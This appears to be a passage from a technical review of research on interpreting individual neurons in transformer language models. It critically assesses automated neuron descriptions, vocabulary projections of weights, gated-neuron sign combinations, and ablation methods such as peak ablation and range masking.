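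The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final output vector at a special token that stands for the whole sentence, not MLP hidden units. These coordinates have no nonlinearity of their own, which may be why they did no better than random directions. The numbers therefore don't apply directly to the neurons that Choi and colleagues described.

Even so, a polysemantic MLP neuron could easily produce the same illusion. If its activation reaches 10 on one feature and 6 on another, its top ten passages will show the first feature in a dataset where that feature is common, and the second in a dataset that lacks the first. Varied text helps, which is why Choi and colleagues combined chats with web pages. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote one particular next token may avoid the illusion. The top passages for these neurons came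 from at least two parts of a mixed corpus, although the study didn't examine activations below the top range.

### Precision and recall

Huang and colleagues treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else. They tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8.

For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit. From these two sets they calculated

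precision = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all fitting strings

recall = fitting strings that activate the neuron / all strings that activate the neuron

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons. So the descriptions contain information about their neurons, but they are wrong in about a third of the cases they cover. Recall depends on how many strings that don't fit the description the testers collected, so a recall of 0.50 doesn't mean that half of a neuron's activations in ordinary text fall outside its description. The test counts any activation above zero, however faint.

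Some errors showed that a description had picked out the wrong property. A neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", but not on days without "on" before them. Another, described as responding to small or minor changes, was about as active on "major" and "drastic" as on "minor". In most cases, though, the extra activations came from unrelated but coherent concepts, as expected of polysemantic neurons.

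Combining neurons improved the fit. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect a description's concept from the activations of several neurons. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons chosen for their similar descriptions, but it was 0.69 with 16 random neurons from the same layer, which makes the individual labels look less important.

### Swapping activations between inputs

A neuron can activate reliably on a concept without the model using that activation, so Huang and colleagues also tested the descriptions by patching. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with "2024". If a set of neurons encodes the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001".

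They built tasks like this for several common concepts, including numbers, places, verbs and people's names. Each task had 256 pairs of inputs and was one that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming the capital of Canada. They then patched a growing share of the neurons in the chosen layers and counted how often the output changed as predicted. They chose the neurons in three ways: by how well GPT-4's descriptions tied them to the concept, by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs, and at random.

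Neurons chosen by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better only for numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons chosen by activation. The activation method had an advantage because it used the test inputs themselves, but its success shows that activations contain information about which neurons matter, and that the written descriptions had lost most of it. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons that tracked a concept best, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect of patching the whole layer. Huang and colleagues found no task on which patching a single neuron changed the answer.

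These results are for the GPT-4 descriptions from 2023. The Transluce descriptions score higher, but a higher score is weak evidence of accuracy here. Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between the original score and F1 was −0.1, although all of these neurons scored in the narrow range above 0.8.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) gives each neuron several descriptions, because a neuron may respond to several things. The method collects 1,000 passages from the top percentile of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had labelled possibly monosemantic, the descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

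To test a description, they generated new text that fits it and compared the neuron's activations on this text with its activations on ordinary text. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that the neuron is more active on a random text that fits the description than on a random ordinary text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. For the second row of the table, they tested each neuron with descriptions of other neurons.

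| Model | Best of five descriptions | Average of five | Earlier single-description method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 XL, descriptions shuffled | 0.65 | 0.52 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the gain from 0.64 to 0.85, which compares the best of PRISM's five descriptions with the older method's single description. The best of five wrong descriptions already scores 0.65 (second row), so the fairest evidence for PRISM is the gap between 0.85 and 0.65. This gap shows that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits the neuron well. PRISM's average description is no better than the older method's, and in Llama it is barely above chance.

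*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from the top passages and splits them into separate conditions, and a clustering program groups similar conditions. GPT-4o then rewrites one description per group for up to five rounds, guided by a simulator's scores. On the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers, this gave 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models.

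The rewriting raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10 compared with the same system without that step, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama. Both versions give each neuron the same number of descriptions, so the gain shows that feedback improves descriptions, but it doesn't show whether several descriptions are better than one. Liu and colleagues compare their system with Transluce's method only through examples.

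One of these examples also casts doubt on NeuronScope's count of meanings. The older method described a neuron as activating on the names of certain US cities, including Rolla in Missouri. NeuronScope lists three meanings for it: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world. These are narrower and wider versions of one concept. NeuronScope clusters a language model's sentences about the neuron, so the number of clusters partly depends on how many ways the model phrases the same idea.

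Both methods still start from the neuron's strongest activations, so neither describes what it does at other activation levels, where it may respond to different concepts.

### What a label predicts about an ablation

If a neuron detects a concept, ablating it should make the model worse at tasks that need the concept without affecting its performance on other tasks. Removing the "snow" unit made a classifier worse at recognising ski resorts, which fits the first part of this prediction. Testing both parts requires tasks that depend on the concept, tasks that don't, and a comparison with ablating other neurons.

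A good label doesn't show which tasks belong in the first group, because it describes only the neuron's input. OpenAI's summary gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help count sentences. Ablating it might not affect whether the model ends its sentences correctly, because the neuron activates only once the full stop is already in the text.

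The model may still perform even a well-chosen task after the ablation if other neurons carry the same information. This is plausible given the classifier results, in which 16 random neurons were nearly as informative about a concept as 16 with matching labels. The label is also a poor guide to which other abilities will survive. Zeroing the supposed "days of the week" neuron would also alter how the model processes "on Facebook", but might hardly affect how it processes a sentence that begins with "Thursday". Choi and colleagues likewise found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

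Bills and colleagues also experimented with scoring descriptions by ablation, a method explained in the online guide *Automated Interpretability*. The experimenter replaces a neuron's activations with those a simulator predicts from the description, then compares the change in the model's output with the change under mean ablation, which fixes the neuron at its average. If the description accounts for the variation that later layers use, the simulated activations should change the output less. This is a stricter test than correlation alone, because errors count only as far as they affect the output. But a description could pass it without indicating what the neuron's activation makes the model do, which depends on the neuron's write vector and on later layers.

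## What do a neuron's read and write weights say about its role?

Researchers can inspect a neuron's read and write weights without running any text through the model. A trained model has only one set of weights, so this approach can avoid the problem that a neuron's apparent meaning may change with the dataset.

### Keys and values

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) compare an MLP layer to a lookup table, calling a neuron's read weights a key and its write vector a value. The key matches some pattern in the text so far, such as a passage that describes a period of time and ends in "a". The value raises the scores of tokens that are likely to come next, such as "while". The activation measures how well the key matches, and it multiplies the value.

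The comparison comes from an earlier kind of network with an explicit memory, which used a softmax to make the weights on its values add up to 1. An MLP layer has no softmax, so many keys can match strongly at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is one example of a paper that still uses this account.

To test the first half of the account, Geva and colleagues took ten random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia and collected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of a neuron's passages. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Patterns in the lower layers mostly concerned wording, such as passages that all end in "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often concerned meaning,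 such as passages about TV shows.

This evidence is weak on its own because the students saw no passages for random directions, and in BERT, random directions had looked about as meaningful as neurons. The evidence also comes from activations, so it doesn't show that anyone can interpret the read weights directly.

### Turning a write vector into a list of tokens

The second half of the account is easier to check against the weights. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, eₜ for token *t*, and the token's logit is the dot product of eₜ with the final residual stream. If a neuron adds aᵢwᵢ to the stream, and we hold the final rescaling fixed, it changes the logit of token *t* directly by

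aᵢ (eₜ · wᵢ)

The part in brackets doesn't depend on the text. Calculating it for every token is called projecting the write vector onto the vocabulary.

Take a stream with only two coordinates and a neuron whose write vector is (2, −1). Suppose the vectors for "other", "day" and "the" are (1.5, −1), (0.5, 1) and (−1, 0.5). The scores are then 4, 0 and −2.5, so the neuron promotes "other", leaves "day" alone and suppresses "the". An activation of 0.5 halves all three scores but keeps their order. A negative activation, which a gated neuron can have, reverses the order.

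Geva and colleagues compared the token at the top of each neuron's list with the token that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 the match rate rose, but only to 3.5 percent, against 0.0004 percent for a random guess. The test is harsh because it allows only one token, from a vocabulary of about 270,000, and one passage per neuron.

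Some neurons fit the account closely. One in layer 15 has "part" at the top of its list, and "part" was the next word in 92 percent of its top 50 passages. Geva and colleagues also selected the 100 neurons whose lists were most dominated by one token. Nearly all were in the upper layers, and for 46 the token matched the continuation of at least one of the neuron's top 50 passages.

The projection may work poorly in the lower layers because it depends on a direction meaning the same thing throughout the model. A write vector in layer 2 may carry information for layer 3 in a form unrelated to the unembedding.

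Even in the upper layers, a neuron's list of top tokens is a poor guide to what the whole layer predicts. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top token differed from every neuron's top token. Ablating one neuron therefore removes one contribution among hundreds, and that neuron's top token may not have been among the layer's likely predictions even before the ablation.

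### Working out what a first-layer neuron responds to

The read weights are harder to translate into words, because they act on a stream that earlier layers have already changed. This problem is small enough to overcome in the first layer. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, used the weights and a single sample text to find hundreds of neurons there in GPT-2 Small that respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text.

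The method relies on six attention heads in the first layer whose attention is spread widely and depends only weakly on which tokens are present. Together they compute roughly a weighted average over the preceding text. Gibson could therefore calculate how much each possible token would add to a neuron's input by passing the token's embedding through the heads' matrices and then through the neuron's read weights. The attention weights also involve a softmax denominator, which varies only slightly with the text for these heads, so Gibson estimated it from the sample text.

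This gives every token in the vocabulary a score for every neuron. For neuron 704, the highest scores included "favour", "centre" and "London", and the lowest included "color", "center" and "Texas", so it should activate on British and other Commonwealth English. The label can't have come from the sample text, because the neuron was inactive on it. Over 1,000 web texts, the estimated contribution of the six heads had a median correlation of 0.95 with their true contribution.

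Gibson fixed the current token as "the" and analysed only the first layer. This analysis is also harder in models that encode position by rotating the queries and keys, because a head may favour different tokens at different distances.

### Dead neurons, detectors and positions

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) studies OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so each neuron's activation is either positive or exactly zero. Three of the paper's findings complicate the key-value account.

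Many neurons were dead, meaning that they did not activate on any of the more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some early layers of the largest model, over 70 percent were dead. One can still project a dead neuron's write vector to get a list of tokens, but on ordinary text the neuron never adds that vector to the stream. Voita and colleagues point out that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in their data.

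Other neurons in the early layers detect particular tokens. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if it activated on at least 95 percent of the occurrences of a group of at most five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which detected variants of one word. They also found similar detectors for sequences of two or three tokens.

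The write vectors of these detectors promote plausible next tokens, as Geva and colleagues would predict, but over 80 percent of them also point away from the tokens that trigger the neuron. Earlier researchers missed this because they looked only at the top of each projected list, and the suppressed tokens are at the bottom. Voita and colleagues interpret this suppression as a way to remove the current token from the residual stream while the prediction of the next one builds up.

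A third group of neurons responds to position, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each activate in certain ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole context. Because these neurons don't respond to a textual pattern that a key could match, Voita and colleagues conclude that MLP layers do more than the key-value account describes.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

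A neuron whose role was an accident of training would have no counterpart in a second model trained from different random weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the highest correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's layer activations, and called a neuron universal if the difference, averaged across the other models, was above 0.5.

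In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 percent) were universal, compared with 1.3 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.2 percent in GPT-2 Small. Universal neurons tend to be inactive most of the time and strongly active occasionally, and most have a clear interpretation. For instance, one activates when the previous token contains a comma, and 18 of the 26 letters have dedicated neurons.

The exact share of universal neurons means little, since Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no principled threshold exists. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) found that 11.3, 5.7 and 2.4 percent of neurons in GPT-2 Small were universal at thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. They also report that zeroing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 hardly needs about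 94 percent of its MLP neurons. That would be surprising, and I would want to see the experiment repeated before relying on it.

Gurnee and colleagues then projected the write vectors onto the vocabulary. They measured the kurtosis of each neuron's token scores, which is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are near zero. They found three kinds of neuron:

- Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050.
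- Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set.
- Partition neurons raise about half of the vocabulary and lower the rest, for example according to whether a token begins with a space.

Prediction neurons become more common after the middle of the model, but suppression neurons outnumber them near the end. The pattern was the same in all five copies of GPT-2 Medium and largely the same in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

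Suppression neurons show why activations and weights have to be considered together. A neuron that suppresses years is much more active when the next token is a year, but its write vector implies that ablating it should directly make years *more* likely. Someone who looked only at its top passages would label it "a year comes next" and might expect the model to get worse at predicting years without it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model has several neurons that promote or suppress the same tokens, and that their errors partly cancel.

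### Two readings and four sign combinations

GPT-2 and OPT have ungated neurons. In a gated neuron, whose activation is SiLU(g) · u, both the gate reading g and the input reading u can be positive or negative, so each sign of the activation can arise in two ways:

| Gate reading g | Input reading u | SiLU(g) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.8 |
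| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.8 |

The activations in the first and last rows have the same sign, so the neuron pushes the stream in the same direction in both. But both readings have changed sign, so the two inputs are opposite along the directions the neuron reads. The activations also differ in size by a factor of almost 15. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a negative gate reading can't produce a large activation unless u is very large in magnitude.

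For strong activations there is a simpler description. When g is large and positive, SiLU(g) is close to g, so

a ≈ g · u = (r_g · x)(r_u · x)

where r_g and r_u are the two read vectors. In the first row of the table this gives 12 instead of 11.8. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) uses the same approximation to describe an open gated neuron as a quadratic function of its input, whereas an active ReLU neuron is a linear one.

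A product can be rewritten with the identity that Chan's four-neuron network used for multiplication:

g · u = ((g + u)² − (g − u)²) / 4

Here g + u is the dot product of x with r_g + r_u, and g − u is the dot product of x with r_g − r_u. With readings of 4 and 3, the right-hand side is (49 − 1) / 4, or 12. With 4 and −3, it is (1 − 49) / 4, or −12. So, once the two read vectors are scaled to the same length, the neuron has large positive activations when the stream points along their sum and large negative ones when it points along their difference. A researcher who projects only r_g or only r_u onto the vocabulary may miss the direction that activates the neuron most.

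In a 2025 study of 12 gated models, Gerstner and Schütze found that the two read vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons. Even so, the two vectors often concern the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with (1, 1). A neuron with these read vectors is strongly positive only when both coordinates are positive, so it picks out a narrower set of inputs than either vector would alone. One such neuron in the language model OLMo-7B had its largest activation on "Oh". Both of its read vectors detect signs that the next word is "well", and the neuron then promotes "well".

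A neuron that writes in the same direction it reads adds more of what is already in the stream. Gerstner and Schütze measured how common this is by comparing each neuron's write vector with its read vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons, and up to half of those in layers 7 to 11, had a write vector with a cosine similarity above 0.5 or below −0.5 with one of their read vectors. Most of these neurons strengthen a direction they detect. In the last few layers of all 12 models they studied, the balance shifts towards neurons that weaken it. Voita and colleagues had found suppression in the early layers of OPT, which is ungated, so findings from ungated models may not carry over to gated ones.

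### A neuron for "again"

Tools that show a neuron's highest and lowest activations miss most of what happens when the gate is negative, because the activations are then small. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present a tool that keeps separate examples for each of the four sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B on 45,734 texts and recorded, for every neuron, how often each combination occurred and which texts produced the most extreme values.

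The main example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its write vector points towards "again", and both of its read vectors point away from it. Since the read vectors are similar, the two readings should usually have the same sign, so the activation should usually be positive. In practice, it was often negative.

- With a positive gate and a negative input reading, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". The activation is negative, so the neuron suppresses "again".
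- With both readings negative, "again" was often the next word or at least a plausible one, for example after "once". The activation is positive but small, and the neuron promotes "again".
- With a positive input reading and either sign of the gate, Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern.

The easiest behaviour to interpret was thus among the weakest activations, so a list of top examples would not have included it. Ablating this neuron could also mislead. Zeroing it should make "again" slightly less likely after "once" and more likely before "meanwhile", and these effects would partly cancel in an average over all text.

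### Splitting a write or read vector into parts

A projected list is easy to interpret only if the neuron has one main role. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes a method, ROTATE, for neurons with more than one. It builds on the observation that neurons with a single clear concept have high kurtosis when projected. Earlier work had linked a set of neurons in Llama 2 7B to single concepts, and the median neuron in that set had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers.

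ROTATE takes one weight vector w and searches for a nearby vector v with higher kurtosis, by minimising

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

The first term favors a v that singles out a few tokens, the second keeps v close to w, and λ sets the balance. Once the search converges, the method hides the tokens that stood out and searches again, for 50 searches in all. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors channels. The search needs no text, and it finds tokens that an ordinary projection would rank low. For 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 97 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's ordinary projection.

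A search like this could produce tidy lists from almost any vector, so the channels need to be checked against what the neuron does on real text. Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each channel and ran two tests on 100 neurons per layer. In the first, a channel passed if text written to fit its description activated the neuron significantly more than other text did. In the second, an AI judge saw a passage that strongly activated the neuron and had to pick out the description of the best-matching channel when it was mixed with four descriptions from other neurons. For comparison, they ran the same tests on directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from activations.

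| Model and layer | Channels that passed: ROTATE | Best autoencoder method | Random | Correct picks: ROTATE | Best autoencoder method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% | 20% |

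ROTATE did better than the alternatives in every row, but in Gemma more than half of its channels failed the first test.

They also ablated single channels, which is finer than ablating a whole neuron. They subtracted one channel's direction from the gate's read vector and measured the neuron's gate activation again. The activation fell to nearly zero on passages that matched the removed channel and hardly changed on other passages. The drop is partly due to the set-up, because they had assigned each passage to the channel with which its residual stream aligned best. The small change on other passages is more informative, since it shows that one can remove part of a neuron's behaviour and leave the rest.

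Descriptions built from many channels also beat Transluce's descriptions of the same Llama neurons. The gap was largest on passages ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where the judge preferred ROTATE's descriptions in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons. This partly addresses the weakness of descriptions based on top examples, though these passages are still near the top of the activation range. The comparison doesn't purely test weights against activations, because the language model that described the channels also saw passages that matched them.

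One gated neuron in Gemma activates positively on technical text about negative and positive quantities, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Its write vector promotes words like "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and "until", "wasn't" and "waiting" when it is negative.

### Effects that pass through later layers

These projections all measure a neuron's direct effect on the logits. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find roles that have no counterpart in the vocabulary, such as tracking position. Some neurons in the last layers barely favour any token and work mainly by changing the scale of the final vector. In earlier layers, a neuron may matter only through its effect on a later component.

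Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in GPT-2 Medium that affects a later attention head in a way that a list of the tokens it promotes would not reveal. Attention heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text. For the median head, the vector that this token contributes is about 19 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attending to it effectively switches the head off. The write vector of neuron 3594 in layer 4 pushes a head in the next layer to attend to the first token. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's positive contribution from that head's input alone, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew.

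Researchers found neuron 3594 from weights, by multiplying neurons' write vectors by the attention head's query matrix and comparing the results with the first token's key. So weights can reveal an indirect effect if one already knows which connection to examine and what to look for. But neuron 3594 also feeds into all the attention heads in 19 later layers, and into those layers' MLPs, which have 4,096 neurons each. How any of these responds depends on what else is in the residual stream, which changes with every text.

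## Does an activation mean a departure from a resting value?

A neuron's weights determine what it adds to the residual stream per unit of activation, but they don't show which activations are normal for it. An activation of 3 is unusual for a neuron that is nearly always close to 0, but normal for one that is nearly always close to 3. Researchers can therefore record a neuron's activations over a large amount of text and interpret each one relative to the neuron's usual value.

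Pochinkov and colleagues propose a model in which a neuron has a default activation, typically zero, when the input contains none of the features it responds to. When those features appear, the activation moves away from the default in proportion to their strength. They based the model on histograms of attention neurons in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Most of these neurons had activations centred at zero, distributed either as a Gaussian (a bell curve) or as a double exponential, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A minority were centred elsewhere, and one had two peaks, neither at zero.

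If this model is right, ablation does harm in two ways, which later work calls deletion and spoofing. It removes the information that the activation carried about the input, and it adds noise by giving later layers a value they rarely or never receive in normal use. Replacing the activation with the same constant on every input removes the same information whatever the constant is. But the noise should grow with the distance between the constant and the neuron's default, so the default should be the least harmful constant.

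### A neuron with two peaks

For a neuron whose activations are distributed symmetrically around zero, the mean, the most common value and zero are all about the same. For less regular neurons, they differ. For example, a hypothetical neuron might be close to +3 on 70 percent of tokens and close to −3 on the other 30 percent. Its most common value is about +3 and its mean is about 1.2 (0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 3), but its activation is never near 1.2 or zero.

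Pochinkov and colleagues therefore proposed peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations on a dataset into narrow bins, find the bin with the most activations, and set the neuron to that bin's midpoint. For the hypothetical neuron, the midpoint is about 3. The table compares the options. A resampled value is a random draw from the neuron's own activations.

| Value written in | Change when the neuron is at +3 | Change when it is at −3 | Average change | Average squared change |
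|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Mean: 1.2 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.52 | 7.56 |
| Peak: 3 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Resample: 3 or −3 | 0 or 6 | 0 or 6 | 2.52 | 15.12 |

Peak ablation changes the activation least on average, but mean ablation has the smallest average squared change, as it does for every neuron. Preferring peak ablation therefore requires assuming that a familiar value that is sometimes badly wrong disrupts later layers less than an unfamiliar value that is always somewhat wrong. This isn't obvious, because on 30 percent of tokens peak ablation gives later layers the value that normally goes with the opposite kind of input.

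This neuron also doesn't fit the working model very well. If its two peaks correspond to two kinds of text, there is no reason to treat one peak rather than the other as the resting value. Peak ablation uses +3 only because the kind of text that produces it is more common in the dataset.

### Peak ablation in four models

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the methods on attention neurons in four models: Mistral 7B and OPT 1.3B, which predict the next token, RoBERTa Large, which fills in hidden words, and ViT Base, which classifies images. They ablated a random 10 percent of the neurons, then 20 percent, and so on up to all of them. At each step they measured how often the model's top answer was correct and its cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. They used 100,000 tokens of text or 1,000 images, and repeated the procedure with three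 random selections of neurons.

For resampling, they took activations from random inputs. The text models received random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT, and ViT received random pixels. With half of the attention neurons ablated, the models had these accuracies, in percent:

| Model | No ablation | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.05 | 51.30 | 49.71 | 48.03 | 17.93 to 27.01 |
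| OPT 1.3B | 55.05 | 44.54 | 42.39 | 41.77 | 25.97 to 29.90 |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.04 | 52.55 | 51.10 | 48.69 | 16.10 to 24.83 |
| ViT Base | 80.32 | 47.72 | 48.65 | 48.65 | 39.29 |

Peak ablation's advantage is clearest in Mistral, where it beat mean ablation by 1.6 percentage points and results varied by at most 0.7 points between selections of neurons. In OPT and RoBERTa, its lead was about as large as the variation between selections. In ViT, the three constants gave statistically indistinguishable results, and the choice of neurons affected the results much more than the choice of constant.

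With 90 percent of the neurons ablated, peak ablation still did slightly better than the other methods in OPT and Mistral. But RoBERTa's accuracy was only 6.4 percent with peak ablation, compared with 10.5 percent with mean ablation and 11.2 percent with zero ablation. Resampling with random tokens gave RoBERTa its lowest loss at that stage. ViT's accuracy was at most half a percent with every method, so the comparison means little. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the model and on how much of it one ablates.

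The experiment is a weak test of the working model because most attention neurons are centred at zero. For these neurons the three constants are nearly equal, so the differences in the table must come mainly from the minority for which the constants differ more. Ablating only that minority would be more informative, as would moving the constant away from the peak step by step to see whether the loss rises steadily. The experiment also doesn't show how close the peak is to the best possible constant, which optimal ablation searches for directly.

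The poor results for resampling may not apply to ordinary resample ablation, which takes values from other realistic inputs, often prompts built on the same template. Random characters and tokens are gibberish, and a neuron's activations on gibberish may be far from its activations on normal text. Text generated by OPT should be more natural, but it was the least harmful of the three sources in OPT and the most harmful in Mistral. Values from realistic inputs can also do a lot of damage. In an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, reported in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), patching lowered accuracy more than zero or mean ablation did, because the patched values push the model towards a wrong answer.

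### The peak depends on the coordinates

Attention neurons have no privileged basis, which causes a particular problem for peak ablation. According to *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026), any invertible change of coordinates inside a head works, not just rotations, even when several heads share one set of value vectors. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) concludes that the attention output determines only the product of the value and output matrices, not the matrices themselves.

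Suppose that a head has just two neurons, which take three combinations of values. One could replace them with two new neurons, equal to their sum and their difference:

| Share of tokens | First neuron | Second neuron | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| 30% | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 |

The most common value of each original neuron is 0, so peak ablation of the whole head sets them to (0, 0), a combination that never occurs. The most common value of each new neuron is 3, so peak ablation sets them to (3, 3). This is equivalent to setting the original neurons to (3, 0), the combination that occurs on 40 percent of tokens. The two versions of the model behave identically before peak ablation.

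Zero and mean ablation of the whole head don't have this problem, because zero stays zero under any such change of coordinates and the mean is equivalent to (1.2, 0) in both versions. But when an experimenter ablates only some of a head's neurons, as Pochinkov and colleagues did at every step before the last, the result depends on the coordinates, whichever constant replaces the activations.

The sum in this example is +3 on 70 percent of tokens and −3 on the rest, like the hypothetical neuron with two peaks, while the first original neuron has peaks at 0 and 3. So an attention neuron may have two peaks, or a peak away from zero, because of the coordinates that training happened to produce. MLP neurons don't have this ambiguity, so running the same experiment on them would be useful.

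### One neuron, several ranges

A neuron with several peaks suggests a different interpretation, in which no value is the default and different ranges of values go with different concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, developed this idea into a method called NeuronLens. For each neuron and each concept *c*, they collect the neuron's activations on inputs that belong to the concept and calculate their mean, μ, and standard deviation, σ. They then assign the concept the range

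[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

If a neuron's activations have a mean of 2 on sports articles and 0 on business articles, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on each, the range for sports runs from 1 to 3 and the range for business from −1 to 1. NeuronLens would link an activation of 2.1 to sports and one of 0.3 to business. Under the resting-value model, 0.3 would instead be a weak response to the same feature that produces 2.1.

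A range this wide includes about 99 percent of a Gaussian distribution, but it also easily includes activations from other concepts. If two concepts have Gaussian distributions with equal standard deviations, fewer than 5 percent of one concept's activations fall in the other's range only when their means are more than four standard deviations apart.

Haider and colleagues tested the ranges by trying to erase one concept at a time. In Llama 3.2 3B, they selected the 30 percent of neurons with the largest average absolute activation on the target concept. Full masking set these neurons to zero on every input. Range masking set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the range for the target concept. A good erasure would make the model fail on the target concept without changing its performance on the others.

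One of the datasets was AG-News, which contains news articles labeled as world, sports, business, or science and technology. The prompt contained a few examples, followed by the article for the model to classify. The experimenters kept only articles that the model classified correctly, so its accuracy before masking was 100 percent. They measured perplexity on text from Wikipedia. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

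| | No masking | Full masking | Range masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the target class | 1.000 | 0.066 | 0.065 |
| Accuracy on the other classes | 1.000 | 0.340 | 0.516 |
| Perplexity | 7.0 | 12.8 | 8.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.53 | 0.510 | 0.533 |

Both methods almost completely remove the model's ability to identify the target class. Range masking does less damage to the other classes, which should have been unaffected, but their accuracy still falls by 0.484, compared with 0.660 under full masking. On DBpedia, which has 14 classes, accuracy on the other classes falls by 0.663 under range masking and 0.912 under full masking. The side effects were much smaller in a version of GPT-2 trained on each task. With half of that model's neurons selected, accuracy on the other AG-News classes fell by 0.063 under range masking and 0.155 under full masking.

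Some of the improvement would probably occur even if the ranges had no meaning, because range masking overwrites fewer activations than full masking. To find out how much, one could zero the same number of activations at random and compare the damage.

The effect on the target class is ambiguous too. In the sports and business example, zero lies in the middle of the range for business, so setting a sports activation to zero both removes evidence for sports and adds evidence for business. The fall in accuracy doesn't show which of these caused the error.

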